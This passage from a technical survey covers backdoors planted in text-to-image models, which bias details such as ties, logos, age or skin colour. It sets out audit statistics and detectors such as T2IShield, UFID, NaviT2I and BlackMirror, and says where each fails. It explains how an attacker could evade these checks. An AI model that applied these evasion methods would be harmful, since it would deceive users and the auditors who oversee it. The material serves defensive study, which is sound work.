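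These payloads are not prompt-aligned. With 20 or more doctored pictures, the cat largely disappeared from the generated images, so checking the images against the prompt could also raise an alarm. The experiments used only Stable Diffusion models and single-subject prompts, and software measured how closely the generated images resembled the memes. People from the targeted groups might recognise a meme in images that the software scored as only partly similar.

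### Adding more categories

One proposal is to add categories for the payloads that filters now miss. The lists have already grown. The Stable Diffusion checker covered only sexual content, while *ProGuard* (2025) uses 11 categories of harm with 28 subcategories, and Wang and colleagues use 15 with 55. NVIDIA's guard lets an operator write a new rule without retraining the model, so a service could already add one about logos or red ties. On tests of such custom policies, the guard scored between 0.72 and 1.00 out of 1, depending on the subject.

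Logos, age, skin colour and mood are all legitimate content, and people make pictures of old men, sad students and shopfronts on purpose. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, untampered Stable Diffusion 2 drew a dark-skinned doctor for 18.2 percent of prompts about a doctor reading. If the payload were a dark-skinned doctor, a rule against it would delete all of those pictures, and never showing a dark-skinned doctor reading would be worse than the backdoor.

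A more careful rule would block an attribute only when the user hadn't asked for it. A guard that reads the prompt and the picture together could try to apply this, but the generator has to fill in what the prompt leaves out. A person in a picture has to look some age. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the possible age groups for a picture of one person, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(a_i \mid y) = 1$$

A filter that blocked any age the prompt didn't request would block every picture of a person unless the prompt stated the person's age. Blocking only one age group would require the defender to know which group the attacker had chosen, and it would skew the remaining pictures towards the other groups. The same problems apply to skin colour and to mood, since even a neutral scene has a mood.

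Logos are the best case for the proposal, because a picture doesn't need one. A publisher that wants no accidental advertising could reasonably block all unrequested logos and accept the loss of some street scenes and football shirts. The rule would be a bigger problem for a general service. If 1 percent of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images contained an innocent logo the user hadn't mentioned, it would block 40 million images a week. Small logos are also easy to miss, as happened when GPT-4o screened Jang and colleagues' training pictures one at a time. But GPT-4o was checking for signs of manipulation, and a newer model asked directly about logos would probably do better.

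More categories would also create more borderline cases. Wang and colleagues found that three existing guard models often disagreed about the same request or response. When they asked people to rate 600 items on a five-level scale from safe to unsafe, the most common rating exactly matched the dataset's label only 52.5 percent of the time. People can at least discuss whether an item is harmful by looking at it, but looking at a red tie in an image doesn't help them decide whether an attacker put it there.

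## Finding an unknown bias by comparing many images

A planted bias changes how often something appears in a model's images, so an auditor has to count how often it appears across many of them. With enough images, even a modest change in the rate is hard to explain as chance. But the auditor has to know what to count, which prompts to use, and what count to expect from a clean model.

### How evidence adds up

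In Naseh and colleagues' president example, each image of a bald man in a red tie multiplies the odds of tampering by 64.6/12.0, the ratio of the tampered rate to the clean one. Each image without the attribute multiplies them by 35.4/88.0. If the images are independent, the factors for a whole batch multiply together. Suppose four images out of six show the attribute:

$$\left(\frac{64.6}{12.0}\right)^4 \times \left(\frac{35.4}{88.0}\right)^2 \approx 136$$

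If one model in 1,000 has this backdoor, that batch raises the probability of tampering from 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. A second batch with the same result raises it to about 95 percent.

The number of images an auditor needs follows approximately from a standard result in statistics:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \hat{p}\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{p} + (1-\hat{p})\,\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-p}$$

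Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models the test would wrongly flag. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tampered rate $\hat{p}$ and the clean rate $p$. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much evidence of tampering an average image from the tampered model provides. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

For the president, $D$ is 1.087 − 0.322, or about 0.77. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 4.61, so the auditor needs about 6 images. For Chinese people eating, the share of old people rose from 43.9 to 68.8 percent, so $D$ is only 0.13 and the auditor needs about 37 images.

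The formula limits false alarms but not misses. An exact calculation for the president shows that a test of six images, with an alarm at four or more bald men in red ties, detects the tampered model only 64 percent of the time. A test of twelve images, with an alarm at five or more, detects it 97 percent of the time and still has a false-alarm rate just under 1 percent. For Chinese people eating, a test of 37 images detects the backdoor about three times out of four, and a test needs about 60 images to detect it 95 percent of the time.

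These numbers also depend on the images being a fair sample. The bias rate varies a lot between prompts, so an auditor should use a different prompt for each image. The auditor should also use the same software to judge the images from both models, so that its mistakes affect both rates.

An attacker can make the test harder by aiming for a smaller effect. If the tampered model drew the bald president only 25 percent of the time, $D$ would fall to 0.06, but an auditor who knew the trigger and the attribute would still need only about 72 images.

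### Searching for the trigger

Now suppose the auditor suspects red ties but doesn't know which words produce them. With 1,000 common words there are a million ordered pairs to test. A 1 percent false-alarm rate on each pair would produce about 10,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search at 1 percent, each test needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $\alpha$, this increases the images per pair only from 6 to 24:

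$$n \approx \frac{\ln(100{,}000{,}000)}{0.77} \approx \frac{18.4}{0.77} \approx 24$$

The whole search takes 24 million images. As before, it would miss some backdoors. Using 24 images detects this one about two times out of three, and making a miss unlikely takes about 40.

The auditor can avoid most of this work by dropping clean pairs early. After each image, the auditor updates the odds and drops the pair once the evidence favours a clean model by 100 to 1. A clean pair reaches that point after about 8 images on average, and a tampered pair is wrongly dropped about 1 percent of the time. Since nearly all the pairs are clean, the search takes roughly 8 million images.

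This search is infeasible for a hobbyist, as Naseh and colleagues concluded, but OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, or 24 million in about an hour. A large company could run the search if it knew the attribute. It would also need the base rate for every pair, and measuring those on a clean model would at least double the work. A weaker bias takes more images to detect. For one as slight as the old Chinese person, the search would take about 146 images per pair without early stopping. If an attacker used three trigger words instead of two, the number of combinations would rise to a billion, and the shorter search would then take about 8 billion images.

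If the auditor doesn't know the attribute either, they can check the same images for 1,000 possible attributes. This requires a stricter false-alarm rate, which raises the number of images per pair only from 24 to about 33. The checking increases far more, since asking 1,000 questions about each of 33 million images means 33 billion questions. The list also doesn't help if the attacker chose an attribute that isn't on it.

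Leakage makes the search much cheaper. For "professor" alone, with 59.7 percent women against 14.7 percent, $D$ is 0.53. To test 1,000 nouns with a 1 percent chance of any false alarm, the auditor needs about 22 images for each, or 22,000 in total. Doubling that would make a miss unlikely. The same calculation for all six backdoors gives very different results:

| Trigger pair | Attribute | $D$, both words | Images to test one known pair | $D$, noun alone | Images per noun when searching 1,000 |
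|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor, cinematic | female | 1.09 | 4 | 0.53 | 22 |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | 0.93 | 5 | 0.088 | 130 |
| president, writing | bald, red tie | 0.77 | 6 | 0.050 | 230 |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 0.61 | 8 | 0.018 | 630 |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 0.38 | 12 | 0.0003 | 36,000 |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 0.13 | 37 | 0.024 | 480 |

For five of the six biases, an auditor could search the nouns with fewer than a million images. The exception is the yellow wall, which hardly leaks from "president", so searching the nouns for it would take about 36 million images. That is not much less than the 48 million needed to search all the pairs without early stopping. An attacker who wants to evade this kind of search therefore has a strong reason to train against leakage.

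### Planted bias looks like ordinary bias

All these calculations rely on a clean reference model, a version known to be untampered. Without one, more images make the measured rate more precise, but they don't show what the rate was before any tampering.

Cai and colleagues distinguish natural biases, which a model learns from unbalanced training data, from backdoor biases, which someone injects on purpose. The two differ in origin, which can't be determined from the images alone. Cai and colleagues define bias as the rate at which an attribute appears minus the desirable rate, and both kinds can produce the same number.

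Untampered models also produce many patterns that the prompt didn't request. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) gave three Stable Diffusion models sets of prompts that differed only in whether they referred to "a person", "a man" or "a woman". Objects that the prompts didn't mention appeared at different rates depending on the gender. In one example, changing "a man playing an instrument" to "a woman playing an instrument" also changed the instrument. The images for "person" were consistently closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman".

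Ordinary phrases can also combine to shift an attribute, much as a planted pair of trigger words does. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neutral prompt for an artist gave 58 percent men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79 percent, while adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84 percent women. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. By comparison, adding "cinematic" to "professor" in the tampered model raised the share of women only from 59.7 to 68.5 percent. An auditor looking for pairs of words with an unusually strong joint effect would find many that nobody planted.

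Another developer's model is a poor substitute for a clean reference, because models have their own quirks. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) prompted three models for photos of a nurse. All three generated mostly women, but most of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were in greyscale, and FLUX's nurses often wore masks. If an auditor used Stable Diffusion as the reference for FLUX, the masks would look like a payload.

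Published base rates aren't a safe substitute either. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* collects estimates of how often Stable Diffusion draws men when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Most are between 58 and 71 percent, but one is 28 percent. The study behind the low estimate used only 50 images, but its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. That study also used different prompts and had people judge the images. A base rate is therefore useful only if the auditor measures it with the same prompts and judge used in the audit.

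Some payloads are easier to recognise than others without a reference. Few people would expect nearly half of all pictures of Einstein writing to show him in a top hat, so that rate would at least raise questions. Changes to the gender, age or skin colour of the people in the pictures are harder to recognise as an attack, because image models are already known to be biased on all three.

### Tools that search for biases

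Researchers have built several tools to find biases that nobody listed in advance. Most were designed for ordinary bias, and they differ in what the auditor has to supply.

Plitsis and colleagues found their phrases with Bias-Guided Prompt Search, which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The auditor names an attribute, such as "male", and a language model writes a prompt one token at a time. Small classifiers read the image model's internal activity and estimate how likely the attribute is to appear. The search keeps the partial prompts with the best combined score:

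$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{prompt}) + \lambda \ln(\text{average probability of the attribute})$$

The first term favours natural wording, and the language model also has instructions not to mention the attribute. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours bias.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary prompts about occupations written by the same language model produced 69 percent men. With a high $\lambda$, the search found prompts that produced 91 percent men. When the researchers had it look for prompts that produced women instead, the share of women rose from 27 to 66 percent. In a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias, ordinary prompts produced 59 percent men, and the search found prompts that produced 76 percent. The search discarded prompts that revealed the gender, which made up between 12 and 22 percent of those it wrote for these two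 models at this setting. It was less successful with race: the share of Black people in the original model's images rose from 6 to 27 percent.

This is close to what an auditor needs when the attribute is known and the trigger isn't. The preference for natural wording also suits backdoors triggered by everyday words. But the search builds prompts word by word, so it would probably find a planted pair only if the first word raised the score. "Professor" would raise it, but "president" would produce almost no sign of the yellow wall. The auditor also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a customer of an online service doesn't have.

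Cohen and colleagues' tool, MineTheGap, doesn't require the auditor to name an attribute. A language model writes a set of prompts, and the tool scores how biased the images for each prompt are. The language model then writes variations on the prompts with the most biased results. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds, with some random new prompts added each time.

To score a prompt without a clean reference model, the tool has a language model write many specific versions of the prompt. For "a photo of a nurse", these might vary the nurse's gender, race and surroundings. CLIP then measures how well each version matches each image. The score is worse if some versions have no matching image, or if some images match none of the versions. On a set of occupations, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.72 with how strongly one gender dominates each occupation in US labour statistics,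 compared with 0.68 for an earlier method.

The score uses the best match for each version, so it depends mainly on whether something appears at all and much less on how often. The president backdoor leaves about a third of the images without a bald man in a red tie, and those images could still match the other versions, so a bias deliberately kept below 100 percent may barely affect the score. As with OpenBias, the language model's output may also never include the planted attribute. If it doesn't include a top hat for Einstein, the images with top hats might count as unmatched, but only if CLIP gives enough weight to the hat.

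*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) presents ViBEx, a tool in which users suggest the possible biases themselves. The user picks two concepts to compare, such as "man" and "woman", and the model generates 50 images of each. The user then types in any visual property, such as smiling or wearing a suit, and CLIP estimates which group it fits better. The user can check the estimate against the images, and decides whether a difference counts as a bias. In four case studies, experts in AI and ethics used ViBEx to find biases in Stable Diffusion 3 that the research literature had not described.

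ViBEx responds quickly and works with any image model, but a comparison within one model can miss a payload that affects both groups equally. For example, a logo in 10 percent of all pictures would be as common in pictures of men as in pictures of women. The user might still notice the logo while looking through the images, although the reviewers in the Silent Branding experiment missed one that was in half of the pictures they saw.

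*RAIGen* (2026) instead describes a search for attributes that a model has learned but rarely draws. This search could help find a backdoor that suppresses attributes rather than adding them.

The published results for these four tools come from ordinary or debiased models, so it is unclear how well they would find a planted bias. Two other methods have been tried on backdoored models.

In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Jordan Vice's group compared four clean models with eight backdoored versions that favoured McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. They used software to caption the images, then counted the objects in the captions. One of their measures is the area under a curve of these counts, which shrinks when a few objects dominate. For the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with trigger words, the area fell from 12.1 to 4.3 on prompts that contained a trigger. On a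 broad set of prompts, only 2.4 percent of which contained a trigger, it rose from 7.1 to 7.8, which would normally indicate less bias.

The individual words were more informative than this overall measure. On the broad set, "green" came up 212 times for the tampered model and 29 times for the clean one, and "cup" came up 223 times compared with 31. Both words fit Starbucks. An auditor who sorted the words by how much their counts had changed would have had a good lead without having to guess the payload first. This only works with a clean reference model and with payloads that captioning software describes.

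Cai and colleagues built the other method, AutoDebias, specifically for backdoors. They gave the detector the trigger, tested detection on only five of their 17 backdoors, and told the image-reading model that the images must contain biases. The 91.6 percent accuracy therefore shows that the image-reading model can usually name a bias when one is present, but not how often it would report a bias in images from a clean model.

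AutoDebias reports an attribute only if its rate exceeds the expected rate by more than a threshold. The main paper gives this threshold as 60 percentage points, but the supplement gives the default as 30. In the supplement's tests, the F1 score was highest at 30 points, at 88.7. It fell to 76.4 at 10 points because the tool flagged too many harmless details, and to 61.3 at 60 points because the tool missed real backdoors. If the expected rate is the clean model's, a threshold of 60 points would miss, on average, five of the six backdoors that Naseh's group planted. A threshold of 30 would still miss the backdoor for an old Chinese person, which raised that attribute's rate by only 25 points. An auditor with a clean reference model and the right two words could detect that backdoor with about 60 images.

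## Detecting and removing backdoors in image models

An auditor can look for a backdoor without access to the model's internals by counting attributes across many images, but has to know which attributes to count. Detectors built specifically for backdoored image models instead examine one prompt at a time while the model is in use and try to tell whether it contains a trigger, so that a service can refuse the prompt. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload in advance, because these detectors rely on side effects that many triggers share, either inside the network or in the generated images.

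The first side effects of backdoors that researchers found are strongest when the trigger changes the whole image. A detector can therefore score well on older attacks but miss a prompt-aligned backdoor, which changes only a detail.

### Attention maps

As a model generates an image, cross-attention produces a map for each token in the prompt, showing which parts of the image that token influences. Normally, the map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "beach" highlights the beach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to force its own content into the image.

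The simpler of their two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another. For a prompt with $L$ tokens, let $M^{(i)}$ be the map of token $i$, averaged over the denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ the mean of all the maps. The test computes

$$F = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert$$

and flags the prompt if $F$ is below a threshold, which means that the maps are unusually alike. The other test uses the covariance of the maps and learns from examples how to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. Both tests need access to the model's internals. They add only about a hundredth of a second to the time it takes to draw a picture.

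Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion hides its backdoor in a LoRA adapter and produces a fixed picture. The test set contained 3,000 prompts with triggers that weren't among the training examples and 3,000 clean prompts written by real users. The simple test had an F1 score of 95.0 on Rickrolling and 78.0 on VillanDiffusion, where about a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. The learned test scored 90.8 and 86.9, an average of 88.9.

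In both attacks, the trigger replaced what the user had asked for, so these scores are weak evidence about payloads that fit the prompt. In a picture of a bald president in a red tie writing a letter, the word "letter" still has its own region, so there is no obvious reason for its map to resemble the map for "president".

### Varying the prompt

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes a detector that needs only prompts and pictures, so customers of an online service could use it even though they can't see attention maps. The detector generates several pictures, each time adding a different random phrase, such as "Iron Man", to the user's prompt. These phrases change the pictures a lot if the prompt is clean, but if it contains a trigger, the backdoor should keep the pictures similar. The detector compares every pair of pictures using an image encoder such as CLIP, and flags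 the prompt if they are too similar overall. The defender needs a few clean prompts to set the threshold.

Guan and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions of celebrity faces and of Pokémon. They report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. UFID averaged 0.89 on both sets of captions. On the faces, it scored 0.96 for VillanDiffusion and 0.87 for the variant of Rickrolling that keeps the prompt and adds an attribute.

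That variant can produce pictures that don't contradict the prompt. UFID's AUC for it fell from 0.87 to 0.69 when other researchers repeated the test with captions of everyday photographs. The original test may have been easier because its captions were all about faces or all about Pokémon, a much narrower range than what users type. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that UFID works less well when the backdoored pictures are as varied as clean ones.

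### Why one changed detail is hard to detect

Both detectors rely on what Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, call trigger dominance. Suppose a prompt consists of a trigger $t$ and other text $r$. Trigger dominance means that replacing $r$ with different text $r'$ hardly changes the picture:

$$M(t, r) \approx M(t, r')$$

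The assumption comes from research on image classifiers, where a trigger typically forces the same label whatever else is in the input. It also holds for an image generator that produces the same cat whenever the prompt contains the trigger.

This assumption doesn't hold for a prompt-aligned backdoor, because its pictures must show everything in the prompt. The more closely the backdoor follows the prompt, the less its trigger dominates the picture. For example, if the user changes "writing a letter at a desk" to "writing on a blackboard", the picture has to change too.

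Zhai and colleagues confirmed this by removing ordinary words from triggered prompts and measuring how much the activity of the model's neurons changed. It hardly changed with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but it did change with BadT2I and with EvilEdit, an attack that edits the weights directly to swap one object for another. They then tested three detectors on 1,000 captions per attack, half of them with triggers. The AUCs below are percentages, so 50 is equivalent to guessing. The T2IShield column shows its learned test, and the last column shows NaviT2I, their own detector.

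| Payload | Attack | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole prompt replaced | Rickrolling | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| fixed picture | VillanDiffusion | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| style added | Rickrolling | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| patch added | BadT2I | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| object swapped | EvilEdit | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |

T2IShield and UFID detect backdoors well when the payload fills the image, but perform close to chance when it is a patch or a single object.

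*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind T2IShield, found the same weakness. T2IShield's learned test had an F1 score of 97.6 on Rickrolling but 1.7 on EvilEdit and zero on BadT2I. The paper's new detector tracks how attention changes during the first few denoising steps. In triggered prompts, attention to the end-of-text token changes unusually slowly. The detector doesn't need a finished image, so it takes about 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3 for T2IShield.

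The new detector's F1 averaged 79.5 over five attacks, compared with 41.5 for the best earlier detector. Half the test prompts were triggered, so flagging every prompt would score 66.7, which makes the average less impressive. On BadT2I, the new detector's F1 was 60.5 and its AUC was 61.3, so it could barely tell triggered prompts from clean ones.

### Neuron activations

NaviT2I doesn't assume that the trigger dominates the picture, only that it affects the network more than an ordinary word does. The program replaces one word of the prompt at a time with a blank and runs only the first denoising step. It skips words such as "the", which are too common to make useful triggers. For each remaining word $k$, it calculates

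$$V_k = \frac{\text{change in neuron activity}}{\text{change in the text embedding}}$$

The division corrects for some words mattering more to the meaning than others. The program then divides the largest $V_k$ by the average of the lower values and flags the prompt if the result is unusually high compared with clean prompts. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean prompts, but no examples of backdoors.

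Zhai and colleagues presented NaviT2I at ICCV 2025, a computer-vision conference. Its AUC averaged 96.3 percent across eight versions of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 78.0 percent for T2IShield's learned test and 69.3 percent for UFID. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds to check a prompt, while T2IShield took 7.5 and UFID took 33. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer, with an AUC of 99.9 percent for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the prompt and 82.8 percent for the one that adds a style.

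The styles and patches in these tests don't contradict most prompts, so NaviT2I has passed a harder test than T2IShield. But the triggers were mostly odd characters, invented words or fixed phrases, and a black-and-white picture or a stamp in the corner is a much bigger change than a red tie. NaviT2I did worst on EvilEdit, whose trigger was the ordinary phrase "beautiful cat". It classified 71.7 percent of prompts correctly in that test, when guessing would get 50 percent.

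A backdoor triggered by a pair of words, such as "president" and "writing", might still be detectable, because removing either word switches it off and so both could have unusually high values. But removing "president" also changes a great deal in a clean model, and the tie is a small part of the difference. The main experiments did not include this kind of backdoor.

The threshold also causes frequent false alarms. Zhai and colleagues set it 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, as they assume, the detector flags about 11.5 percent of clean prompts.

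### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, returned to detection without access to the model. They first tried flagging pictures with low CLIP similarity to their prompts. This had an average F1 score of 65.6, slightly below the 66.7 for flagging everything. Most of the attacks they tested changed one object or the style, while CLIP similarity compares the whole picture with the prompt.

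BlackMirror therefore compares the individual objects in the prompt with those in the picture. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a second model that reads images lists those in the picture several times. BlackMirror keeps the picture objects that appear in at least half of those lists. Any object in only one of the two final lists is suspicious, but it might be either a payload or an ordinary tree that the user didn't mention.

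To tell these apart, the program writes new versions of the prompt and draws $N$ more pictures. It makes the new versions by deleting objects that the picture showed correctly, on the assumption that these have nothing to do with the trigger. For an unexpected object $o$, it averages the image-reading model's confidence $s_i(o)$ that picture $i$ contains it:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(o)$$

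An object is probably a payload if it keeps appearing, and probably there by chance if it appears only occasionally. For a missing object, the program averages the confidence that it is absent. Similar checks cover patches and styles. By default, the program draws five pictures and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.999.

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror against eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, usually with 200 prompts for each payload, half of which contained a trigger. BlackMirror detected 95.4 percent of the triggered prompts on average and wrongly flagged 15.1 percent of the clean ones. Without its second stage, it would have flagged 93.1 percent of the clean prompts. The table compares BlackMirror with UFID on five of the attacks.

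| Payload | Attack | BlackMirror F1 | BlackMirror false alarms | UFID F1 | UFID false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object swapped | BadT2I | 87.0 | 14.3% | 66.7 | 52.0% |
| fixed picture | VillanDiffusion | 80.0 | 28.1% | 90.9 | 0% |
| patch added | BadT2I | 90.6 | 16.0% | 68.9 | 60.0% |
| style added | Rickrolling | 90.9 | 20.0% | 62.5 | 68.4% |
| style added | BadT2I | 85.7 | 28.0% | 71.0 | 60.0% |

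UFID did better than BlackMirror only when the backdoor made the model produce the same image every time. In the same tests, BlackMirror's average F1 was 89.5, slightly higher than NaviT2I's 87.1, even though NaviT2I has access to the model's weights. NaviT2I raised fewer false alarms (9.3 percent).

### Would these detectors catch a red tie?

BlackMirror is in principle the best suited of these detectors to prompt-aligned backdoors, because it lists things the user didn't ask for. Its second stage would probably let most of them through, though. An average confidence above 0.999 is only possible if the object appears in all five pictures. The president backdoor produced its payload 64.6 percent of the time, so the chance of five in a row is

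$$0.646^5 \approx 0.11$$

For the short prompt with a rate of 88.6 percent, this check would detect the backdoor about 55 percent of the time. A logo that appears in 45 percent of pictures would pass 98 percent of the time. Naseh and colleagues kept their bias rates below 100 percent to avoid making users suspicious, which would also help the backdoor pass this check. The defender could lower the threshold, but more clean prompts would then fail.

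Deleting objects from the prompt can also switch off the backdoor that BlackMirror is meant to confirm. The picture shows the president correctly, so BlackMirror treats "president" as safe and may delete it, which removes half of the trigger. Attributes such as age and skin colour might not reach this stage, because a list of objects might only contain "man".

BlackMirror follows the classification of backdoors by Lin and colleagues, who also propose, in their benchmark, a type that adds an object and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. That type is the closest to a hidden logo, but it isn't among the eight attacks in BlackMirror's main test. None of the main tests for these detectors includes a detail that appears only some of the time, a shift in age or skin colour, or a payload without a trigger. Payloads without a trigger are a problem for the whole approach. T2IShield and NaviT2I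 learn what is normal from clean prompts, but if a logo or a gloomy mood can appear with any prompt, no prompt is certain to be free of the payload.

The tests also contain far more triggers than real use would. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains the trigger, which is more often than Naseh and colleagues' word pairs would appear even if the words occurred together as often as chance predicts. With the error rates that Li and colleagues measured, BlackMirror would raise about 3,000 false alarms for each real trigger it caught. NaviT2I would raise about 1,900 for each trigger present, whether or not it caught that trigger. A service that refused every flagged prompt would reject between a tenth and a sixth of its ordinary requests. An auditor could still use the alarms as leads if the same few words kept causing them.

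Newer attacks reportedly evade several of these detectors. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that evades T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I.

### Damage to nearby prompts

Defenders might have a better chance of finding a backdoor through the damage it does when no trigger is present. When Chen and Zhu re-created Rickrolling, it also distorted ordinary prompts close in meaning to the payload, an effect they call semantic drift. They measured the drift of a prompt $x$ by comparing the clean encoder $f$ with the tampered encoder $\hat{f}$:

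$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

For a backdoor that blurs pictures, prompts about blur drifted 3.2 times as far as matched control prompts. This ratio falls between those for the black-and-white and dog backdoors.

Chen and Zhu attribute the damage to two conflicting aims in the attacker's training. It pulls triggered prompts towards the payload's embedding but is also meant to keep all clean prompts in place. The payload's own embedding therefore moves little, and the space around it has to stretch. Prompts in that region move in a few shared directions, which distinguishes the damage from random noise.

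The drift can also affect the pictures. With the black-and-white backdoor, the match between picture and prompt fell significantly for related prompts, in the worst cases by 0.10 on the CLIP scale, or about a third. With the dog backdoor, the match did not differ significantly between related and unrelated prompts.

These results suggest a search that none of the detectors above performs. A defender with both encoders could run a very large number of phrases through them and sort the phrases by drift. This would take far less computation than the searches in the previous section because it requires no images, and the defender could get hints about the payload from the top phrases without guessing the trigger. Chen and Zhu did not test such a search. Anyone with the clean encoder can already detect a change by comparing the weights, so drift would mainly help to explain the change. An encoder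 fine-tuned for legitimate reasons would also drift.

The search would also miss tampering in the denoiser, where BadT2I puts its backdoors. Even some attacks on the text encoder leave almost no drift. When Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor that adds one new token and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, related and unrelated prompts gave nearly the same results.

### Rewording the prompt

A defender may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) slightly alter every prompt before it reaches the text encoder. They swap some words for synonyms or translations, so "white cat" might become "white gato". They also replace foreign look-alike characters with Latin ones and add, delete or swap a few letters.

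This works because a backdoor moves the trigger's embedding but leaves many nearby embeddings unchanged. In one attack, "beautiful car" produced a picture of a chow chow, while the misspelling "beautful car" still produced a car. In tests of two triggers per attack, the changes cut the success rate from 100 percent to zero for Rickrolling and the chow chow backdoor, and from 99 and 100 percent to 28 and 30 percent for VillanDiffusion.

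Chew and colleagues used only FID to measure how their defence affected users' images, and the score improved in every case. But FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches what the user typed, and a prompt with random misspellings and foreign words could produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing. *PEPPER*, a later defence from largely the same group, develops the approach further.

Rewording the prompt is promising against rare triggers that work only in their exact form, but it might do less against a pair of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing". Naseh and colleagues trained their backdoors on captions with varied wording, so "a president composing a letter" may still set off the bias. Chew and colleagues did not test word-pair triggers. Rewording also does not help against a logo or mood that needs no trigger.

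Prompt rewriters in current image generators may accidentally disable some fragile triggers, but they could also activate others by adding a trigger word the user never typed.

### Retraining and erasing

Retraining on clean data often weakens a backdoor without removing it, as happened with BadT2I and the word-pair backdoors. Concept erasure is a more targeted method that edits the weights so that the model treats a chosen word or phrase as if it meant something else or nothing at all. It is fast, but the defender has to specify which concept to erase.

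T2IShield finds the trigger by repeatedly splitting a flagged prompt. It generates a picture from each half, keeps the half whose picture still resembles the original, and continues until one token is left. This search had an F1 score of 86.4. T2IShield then edits the model to treat that token like an empty prompt. The paper compares two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, reduced the attack's success rate from 97 to 1 percent. It also raised the similarity between the pictures and those generated from trigger-free prompts from 0.52 to 0.85.

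The other method, UCE, edits the cross-attention layers. It reduced the average success rate to 20 percent, but three of the 16 triggers, including "coffee", still worked every time. The similarity stayed at 0.53, so the pictures were still wrong even where the payload was gone. Wang and colleagues suggest that these methods work poorly because they are meant to erase meaningful concepts, such as an artist's style, while many triggers are meaningless characters.

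The search for the trigger would fail if the trigger were a pair of words, such as "president" and "writing". Once the search splits the prompt between the two words, neither half activates the backdoor, and the program marks the prompt as a false alarm. Even if a defender found the pair some other way, making the model ignore "president" would leave it unable to draw a president. The similarity score wouldn't reveal this harm, because the comparison pictures come from prompts without the trigger.

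Erasing the payload instead may not work. The president backdoor learned to draw the red tie from captions that didn't mention it, so an edit that changes how the model responds to "red tie" may stop users from getting red ties when they ask for them but leave the planted ones in place. This may be part of the reason two of the three judges in *AutoDebias* still found the planted race in nearly every picture after such an edit.

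Removing the trigger doesn't necessarily repair the rest of the model. Chen and Zhu argue that editing one token leaves the embeddings of other prompts almost where the attacker moved them. Someone who asks for a black-and-white photograph could still get a colour one after a repair that counts as a complete success. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. A defender who has a clean encoder could use it instead, unless the model contains other fine-tuning worth keeping.

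### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better detectors might fix the failures described so far, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can exist for some backdoors, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their results concern classifiers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. In their scenario, a company trains the classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the company slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

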